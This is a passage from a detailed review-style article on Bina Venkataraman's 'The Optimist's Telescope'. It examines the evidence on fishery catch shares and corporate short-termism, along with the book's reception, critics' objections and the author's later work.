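Fishers can overfish even if all of them are patient. If 100 equal boats fish the same waters and one captain throws back a tonne of young fish that will weigh 1.5 tonnes next year, he can expect to catch only about a hundredth of them, or 15 kilograms. That is a bad trade however much he cares about next year, so he keeps the fish. The other captains make the same calculation, and together they catch fish faster than the fish can breed.

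A regulator can close a fishery once the boats have landed a fixed total. If the total is low enough and the regulator enforces it, the fish recover. But each captain then tries to catch as much of the total as he can before the closure, so he buys a faster boat and goes out in bad weather. Everyone lands fish at once, and the price collapses. According to DSHR's Blog, crews in the "derby days" that the book describes also killed and dumped immature fish.

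A catch share guarantees a captain, say, 1% of the total catch. He can then fish in any week he likes and wait for a good price. It still doesn't pay him to throw back the tonne of young fish, because the other owners get 99% of the benefit. But he has more reason to accept a cut in the total. If cutting it by 20% this year would allow totals 50% higher later, he loses a fifth of his catch now and can count on 50% more later, because a faster boat can't take his share. If he can sell the share, he may also benefit right away, because its price may rise as soon as buyers expect a recovery.

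Venkataraman's main example is red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico, where the commercial fleet got catch shares in 2007. She quotes a fisherman, Buddy Guindon, who says that such programmes can turn pirates into stewards. The snapper recovered, but regulators also took two steps to reduce snapper deaths, which would have helped the fish even without catch shares. They cut the total allowed catch from 9.12 million pounds to 6.5 million in 2007 and 5 million in 2008, and acted to reduce the number of young snapper that died in shrimp nets.

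Recreational anglers, who have no catch shares, are entitled to about half of the red snapper catch. For 2017, regulators at first gave private anglers a three-day season in federal waters, while commercial crews could fish all year. This contrast is good evidence that catch shares end the race to fish. But the stock was recovering even though about half of the catch was outside the catch-share system, which is credited with the recovery.

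The 2018 federal assessment, SEDAR 52, concluded that Gulf red snapper were no longer overfished and were being fished sustainably, though the stock had until 2032 to reach its target. Regulators had recently lowered the threshold for calling the stock overfished, which made it easier to conclude that it no longer was. In 2021 a separate count funded by Congress initially put the population at about 110 million fish, roughly three times the earlier federal estimate. Many of them lived over open seabed, away from the reefs where people usually fish. The recovery may be real, but the species was probably never as close to extinction as the story suggests.

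Lobster fishermen on Mexico's Pacific coast belong to cooperatives with exclusive rights to stretches of coast, so outsiders can't take what they leave. Venkataraman says in the talk that they have protected their harvest for nearly a century and measure their catch to avoid taking breeding lobsters. She treats the fishery as a shared heirloom. It helps that spiny lobsters stay fairly close to home and that the villages are remote, but neither condition applies to tuna fishing on the high seas.

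Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham (2008) collected catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded catch. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without. They also estimated that if all fisheries had adopted catch shares from 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003, instead of 27%.

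The effect is large, but early adopters of catch shares, such as New Zealand and Iceland, also had good fisheries science and could enforce their rules. Costello and his colleagues tried to adjust for such differences, but catch records can't show all of them. Catches are also an imperfect guide to how many fish are in the sea, since a catch can fall because of a new rule or a lost market.

Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith (2017) paired each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not, and compared the two before and after the change. On average, catch shares lengthened the season, as expected if crews no longer have to race for fish. Timothy Essington (2010) studied 15 North American catch-share programmes and found that catches and fishing rates became steadier, but fish populations did not generally grow. This makes sense if the limit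 on the total catch does most to conserve fish, while the shares make that limit easier to live with.

Catch shares can also become concentrated among a few owners. A 2017 investigation by the Alabama news site AL.com found that a few dozen people controlled about three quarters of the commercial red snapper quota. Some of them leased it to working crews and no longer fished. An owner who leases out quota still profits from a healthy stock, but the crew on the water has little stake in it. On DSHR's Blog, David Rosenthal writes that he isn't sure anyone could have introduced catch shares before the fishery was in serious trouble. If he is right, they may be better at remedying a crisis than preventing one.

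### Companies

The book claims that shareholders lose more money to executives' legal habit of boosting near-term profits through bad long-term decisions than to fraud. Venkataraman relies on the work of the economist John Graham, who with Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this cost the company some value. The answers are probably honest, because people seldom admit to such unflattering behaviour unless they think it normal.

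In a follow-up article in 2006, Graham and his colleagues argued that companies chasing earnings targets had destroyed more value than the recent high-profile frauds, but a survey of what executives would do can't establish how much value was lost. The frauds that make headlines are also only part of all fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated that corporate fraud, including undetected fraud, destroys 1.6% of the value of US shares a year, or about $830 billion in 2021. No one has shown that legal short-termism costs shareholders more than this.

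Stephen Terry (2023) made one of the most careful estimates of how much the pressure to meet profit forecasts costs the whole economy. He found that research spending grew more slowly at companies that only just met analysts' forecasts than at companies that only just missed them, which suggests that some had cut research to reach the target. Using a model of the economy, he estimated that this pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. After 50 years, that would leave the economy about 2.5% smaller, which is a lot of money but too little to suggest widespread recklessness. In the model, the pressure also benefits shareholders somewhat by restraining managers who would overspend on research for their own reasons. Much of the harm falls on everyone else, who would have benefited from the discoveries.

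The Harvard law professor Mark Roe thinks the problem of corporate short-termism is exaggerated. In *Missing the Target* (2022) he points out that US companies' research spending has risen relative to the economy, when severe, widespread short-termism should have made it fall. Investors have also paid very high prices for companies like Amazon and Tesla, whose profits lay far in the future. Roe accepts that some companies are short-sighted, but doubts that this does much damage overall, since other companies can pursue the opportunities they miss. Total research spending could easily rise despite an effect as small as Terry's, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

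The book presents Eagle Capital Management, an investment firm that lagged for five years and then made up the losses in 1999 and 2000, as a model of patience. The firm earned more than 13% a year on average from 1998 to 2018, over twice the return of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In the passage quoted on DSHR's Blog, Venkataraman describes markets as plummeting in both 1999 and 2000, but the S&P 500 rose by about a fifth in 1999. A more serious problem is that many other patient firms must have lagged for five years and then lost their clients, and books about foresight don't include them.

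Rosenthal, who has money with a firm that invests in a similar way, makes a better objection, which is that Eagle did well because most of its competitors were doing something else. It could buy good companies cheaply only while other investors undervalued them. If everyone had taken the long view, he argues, the 2008 financial crisis wouldn't have happened, but Eagle's results would have been ordinary. So Eagle's success is some evidence that other investors were short-sighted, but not that patience would pay this well if they all changed.

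Venkataraman also wants companies to change what they measure. She told Kaye that growth in market share or customer loyalty is a better indicator of long-term value than quarterly earnings. That is sometimes true, but the lenders in Andhra Pradesh were also growing fast until the collapse.

A simpler reform is to report profits less often. From 2007 to 2014, Britain required listed companies to publish updates between their half-yearly reports. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shiva Rajgopal (2017) found that neither introducing the rule nor dropping it had a detectable effect on how much companies invested. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports, and those that stopped tended to lose analyst coverage. But the British updates could be brief and largely descriptive, so dropping the requirement was a mild change. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha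 and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) found that investment fell substantially at American companies that had to report more often between 1950 and 1970.

In September 2025, President Trump called for US companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, said the commission would propose a rule to allow this. The older American evidence gives some reason to expect that companies that switch will invest more. But if American companies respond as British ones did, most will keep reporting every quarter because their investors expect it.

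## How the book was received and used

Most professional reviewers liked *The Optimist's Telescope*, and they wrote more about its stories than about whether its remedies work. In a New York Times Book Review piece excerpted on Book Marks, the economist Robert H. Frank praises Venkataraman's "storyteller's eye" and calls her deeply informed about the science. He also describes her as "confidently insisting" that impatience is not a fixed human trait. That description fits her TED talk better than her more guarded remarks to Duke.

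The Washington Post's reviewer called the book "wise but not wonkish" and enjoyed its range, from nuclear plants to basketball, where the coach Gregg Popovich rested his star players during the season so that they wouldn't get hurt later. The reviewer thought readers need only realism and imagination, whether they want to lose a few pounds or avert a climate catastrophe.

Two trade magazines reviewed the book in May 2019, three months before it came out. Kirkus Reviews (2019) mostly summarised it, called it a timely reminder, and picked out Venkataraman's suggestion that weather forecasters show pictures of damage from past storms when they predict a new one. Publishers Weekly found it thought-provoking and recommended it to people who want to make better decisions in their own lives.

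The Publishers Weekly review also claims that emails praising doctors for careful prescribing worked far better than attempts to micromanage them. This overstates the emails' advantage, since having doctors justify prescriptions in writing reduced prescribing slightly more than the emails did in Meeker's trial while both measures were running.

At the end of 2019, the Financial Times named *The Optimist's Telescope* a top business book, and NPR, Amazon and the radio programme Science Friday listed it among the best books of the year, according to the Metcalf Institute, which trains journalists to cover science. Goodreads users were less enthusiastic, giving it an average of about 3.5 out of 5 across 601 ratings by March 2026.

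Many of the disappointed readers already knew the research. Milo and the Calf's *Venkataraman's The Optimists Telescope* (2020) says that the stories were new but most of the ideas were not, and recommends the book to people who haven't read much behavioural economics. Derek Ouyang, who teaches some of the same topics, thought Venkataraman had the right insights but added little to them. He nearly gave up at the chapter on glitter bombs. Venkataraman took the name from the time she glitter-bombed a friend who was running a race, and Ouyang didn't think medical research and spaceflight needed such a flashy name.

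### Whether the remedies can grow

David Rosenthal's review on DSHR's Blog raises more serious objections. For the book, Venkataraman had interviewed him about how digital records survive. He calls her collection of successes impressive, but he thinks every one of them would be very hard to scale up to the size of the problem.

Some of Rosenthal's reasons are practical. Colleagues can't go over doubtful prescriptions in person with every family doctor, and they have no influence on the antibiotics that farmers give to animals. Montessori schools may serve children better than constant testing does, but their results are harder to measure, which makes opening more of them harder to justify. Rosenthal also doubts the value of large prizes for inventors. The Longitude Prize spurred John Harrison to build clocks accurate enough to navigate by, and recent prizes have helped develop private spacecraft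 and driverless cars, but he says none of the recent successes has produced technology that helps with the crises that worry him most, such as climate change.

Several of the book's examples are already large, however, so "every one" is too strong. Premium Bonds have reached at least a fifth of British citizens, the letters about antibiotics went to practices all over England, and Venkataraman says in her TED talk, transcribed on the language-learning site LingQ, that more than 30 North American fisheries have catch shares or something similar. But the letters reduced prescribing by only 3.3%, and nobody knows how much extra saving the Premium Bonds have produced. A remedy seems able to spread across a country if it is cheap and requires little of anyone, but such a remedy may not achieve much.

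Venkataraman's better example of a large shared heirloom is the US national parks. She told GBH (2019) that they show how a society can create institutions, funding and norms to protect something until it becomes part of the country's identity. This partly answers her worry that heirlooms come more easily to small communities. But a national park has a boundary, and one government can keep loggers out of it. No government can keep other countries' emissions out of the atmosphere, and a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with all the countries that don't.

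### Who has the information

Rosenthal also objects to the premise that people make bad decisions despite having information about the consequences. He points out that the tobacco industry, and later the fossil fuel industry, spent decades and a great deal of money confusing the public. He thinks social media have made this easier.

He also cites research by Joshua Plotkin and Alexander Stewart on what they call information gerrymandering. People often decide how to vote partly by looking at what those around them think. Two parties may have equal support, but one party's supporters mostly talk to each other, while the other's are spread out so that they form a slight majority among the contacts of many wavering voters. The second party will then win over some of those voters, while the first wastes its influence on people who already agree with it. This bias can appear even if nobody spreads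 false news. Plotkin and Stewart predicted the effect with a mathematical model and then produced it in experiments with thousands of people.

At Venkataraman's MIT seminar, the journalist Anil Ananthaswamy raised a similar question when he asked what to do about readers who would believe a politician or a celebrity before a scientist. According to Knight Science Journalism, she replied that how people receive and evaluate information matters, as does whom they trust, and that this is one reason she focuses on the gap between knowledge and action. This doesn't really answer Rosenthal, because people who have been misled don't have the knowledge in the first place.

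One of the book's disaster stories suggests a better answer. In 1998 Thailand's head meteorologist, Smith Dharmasaroja, called for a network of sirens to warn of tsunamis. His superiors argued that sirens might make tourists think the coast was unsafe, and the government replaced him. Six years later the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, including thousands in coastal Thailand. The officials had ignored a warning, which is recklessness in Venkataraman's sense, but the tourists on the beach never received one. Her premise can therefore be true of the people in charge without being true of the people who get hurt.

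The same distinction applies to tobacco. The companies understood the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them, but cigarettes stayed profitable for decades and most of the harm fell on other people, so it would be odd to call the companies short-sighted. Helping such a company imagine the future more vividly would be useless. Laws are needed to force it to disclose what it knows or pay for the damage.

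Venkataraman leaves room for this. She told Kaye that nudges (measures that steer people's choices without forcing them) are not a panacea, and that laws and regulations sometimes work better. Still, her first explanation tends to be psychological. When Kaye asked about the hostility towards young climate activists such as Greta Thunberg, Venkataraman attributed at least some of it to guilt among older public figures who know about the crisis and aren't helping to solve it. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves out the organised campaigns that Rosenthal has in mind.

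### Politics and the missing model

The futurist Bryan Alexander, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in March 2020, thinks it avoids politics. He calls it a rather conservative book despite its progressive leanings, because Venkataraman wants to improve institutions "without upsetting or reforming them". He notes that many of the experts she interviews are very wealthy, that she admires the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, and that she says little about using state power to make people plan ahead. He wonders whether politics is one of the main reasons foresight is so hard.

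Admiring Burke doesn't prove much, because his description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born is close to Venkataraman's idea of an heirloom and would appeal to an environmentalist of any party. Some of what she supports would certainly upset people. In her talk she praises states that have freed their elections from the immediate interests of campaign financiers. She told Kaye that there are better ways to allocate voting power among shareholders. One Goodreads reader's summary of the book also includes a tax on every financial transaction.

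Alexander describes the talk's emphasis more accurately. Venkataraman gives campaign finance half a sentence and doesn't name a state, but she explains perennial grains in detail. She also doesn't say why the reform would make politicians think further ahead. A senator who no longer needs donors still faces the next election on the same date. That senator might be freer to back a policy that hurts a donor's profits now and helps everyone later, but someone would have to compare states with and without the reform to find out.

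The remedies with the best evidence, such as the emails to doctors, don't change how much money or power anyone has, which is probably one reason researchers could test them. A transaction tax or a change in shareholder voting would take money or power from people who can afford to fight it. The book is much more useful to a manager who already wants to plan ahead than to a campaigner who has to defeat opponents of long-term planning.

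Alexander also complains that Venkataraman approaches her topic from many directions, rather like Malcolm Gladwell, without building a thesis or a model. Another Goodreads reader admired her research but found the examples jumbled, and thought the five lessons in the coda could have organised the whole book. The designer Jorge Arango is more forgiving. He says readers have to work out for themselves how to apply the lessons, but that explaining each one at length would have made the book too long.

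Venkataraman does state a clear thesis, which is that bad measures, bad rewards and a lack of imagination cause much of our short-termism. But she gives no method for telling which of the three is to blame in a particular case, and this matters because they call for different remedies. For example, she offers two explanations for the slow response to Ebola. If health officials failed to imagine the epidemic, they need to rehearse for one. If they feared the economic damage, they need protection from governments that would punish them for raising the alarm.

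### Personal habits and public decisions

A Goodreads reader called Heidi disliked how the book jumps from going to the gym to corporate research budgets. She thought long-term thinking by people and long-term thinking by organisations were "very different issues", and that it was a little insensitive to treat them together.

Venkataraman can reply that similar mistakes occur at both levels. In one of the book's examples, taxi drivers with a daily earnings target go home early when it rains, although they could earn more by staying out, and work long hours on sunny days, when few people want a taxi. This looks a lot like a company sacrificing a good project to meet a quarterly target. The example may not be sound, since Henry Farber (2015) found little sign of this behavior in five years of New York taxi records. But the general point doesn't depend on it, because the antibiotic and fishery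 cases also show people responding to what others count and reward.

Even so, Heidi has found a real weakness. Venkataraman told GBH that she once hiked in the Hudson Valley without tick repellent, though she knew Lyme disease was common there, and then ignored a rash on her leg. Eight months later her knee swelled to the size of a grapefruit, and she needed months of treatment. She says the same kind of thinking stops us from acting on climate change. But she was the one who fell ill, so she had a strong reason to behave differently next time. A factory owner may never suffer from his own pollution, so he could become perfectly patient and still go on polluting, just as patient captains can go on overfishing, unless someone changes what he gains from it.

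### Covid-19 and later work

Venkataraman's talks probably brought the book's ideas to a much larger audience than the book did. Her TED talk, which she gave before the book was published, had about two million views, according to a reproduction of her TED speaker page. She also spoke at the Long Now Foundation, which is building a clock, discussed in the book, to run for 10,000 years. Arango found the book through that talk, which he thought was one of the most relevant to long-term thinking among the foundation's seminars he had heard in recent years.

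Covid-19 began to spread a few months after the book came out and gave it a new use. At an online event held by the Metcalf Institute in September 2020, Venkataraman discussed the book and then took questions from David Boardman, a journalism dean at Temple University. The organisers asked whether people can think ahead better "even amid urgent crises".

On BookDNA, a site where authors recommend books, one admirer says she hoarded toilet paper weeks before the 2020 shortage and relates to the book's frustration with people who are too distracted to plan. Her story also illustrates Heidi's objection. Buying early was prudent for one household, but the shelves emptied when thousands did the same. If everyone had bought early, the shortage would have come sooner.

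The pandemic made Venkataraman's complaint about ignored warnings look timely, but it doesn't show which of her explanations is correct. An example in the book suggests what might happen afterwards. According to a Goodreads reader's summary, earthquake insurance purchases rose sharply after the 1989 San Francisco earthquake and fell back to their old level within ten years. If people treat pandemics the same way, spending on preparation will shrink again in the early 2030s unless some institution has a duty to maintain it.

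By then Venkataraman had returned to journalism. She ran The Boston Globe's editorial page from 2019 to 2022, overseeing its opinion coverage during the pandemic. She later joined The Washington Post as editor-at-large for strategy and innovation, and became its first "columnist of the future". Her speakers' agency, Stern Strategy Group, reports that she has since left the Post. According to her website, she has taught at MIT since 2011.

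Venkataraman's comments on artificial intelligence follow from the book's argument. In 2019 she told Kaye that many consumer technologies keep people chasing instant gratification, and that we carry "virtual casinos" in our pockets. In a more recent talk for business audiences, she warns leaders against adopting AI just because it cuts costs immediately. She wants them to consider how and when to use it, so that it complements human judgment rather than impairing it.

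For example, a law firm that replaces its trainees with AI saves their wages this year. In ten years it may have too few experienced lawyers to notice when the AI is wrong, a risk that won't have appeared in its quarterly accounts. But a firm that holds back may lose its clients to cheaper rivals well before then, so taking the long view doesn't settle how quickly it should adopt the technology. Venkataraman also discussed whether people need a clearer line between themselves and machines that sound human with her fellow columnists Josh Tyrangiel and Amanda Ripley, in a podcast listed as Chartable's *Do we actually want AI that seems human?*
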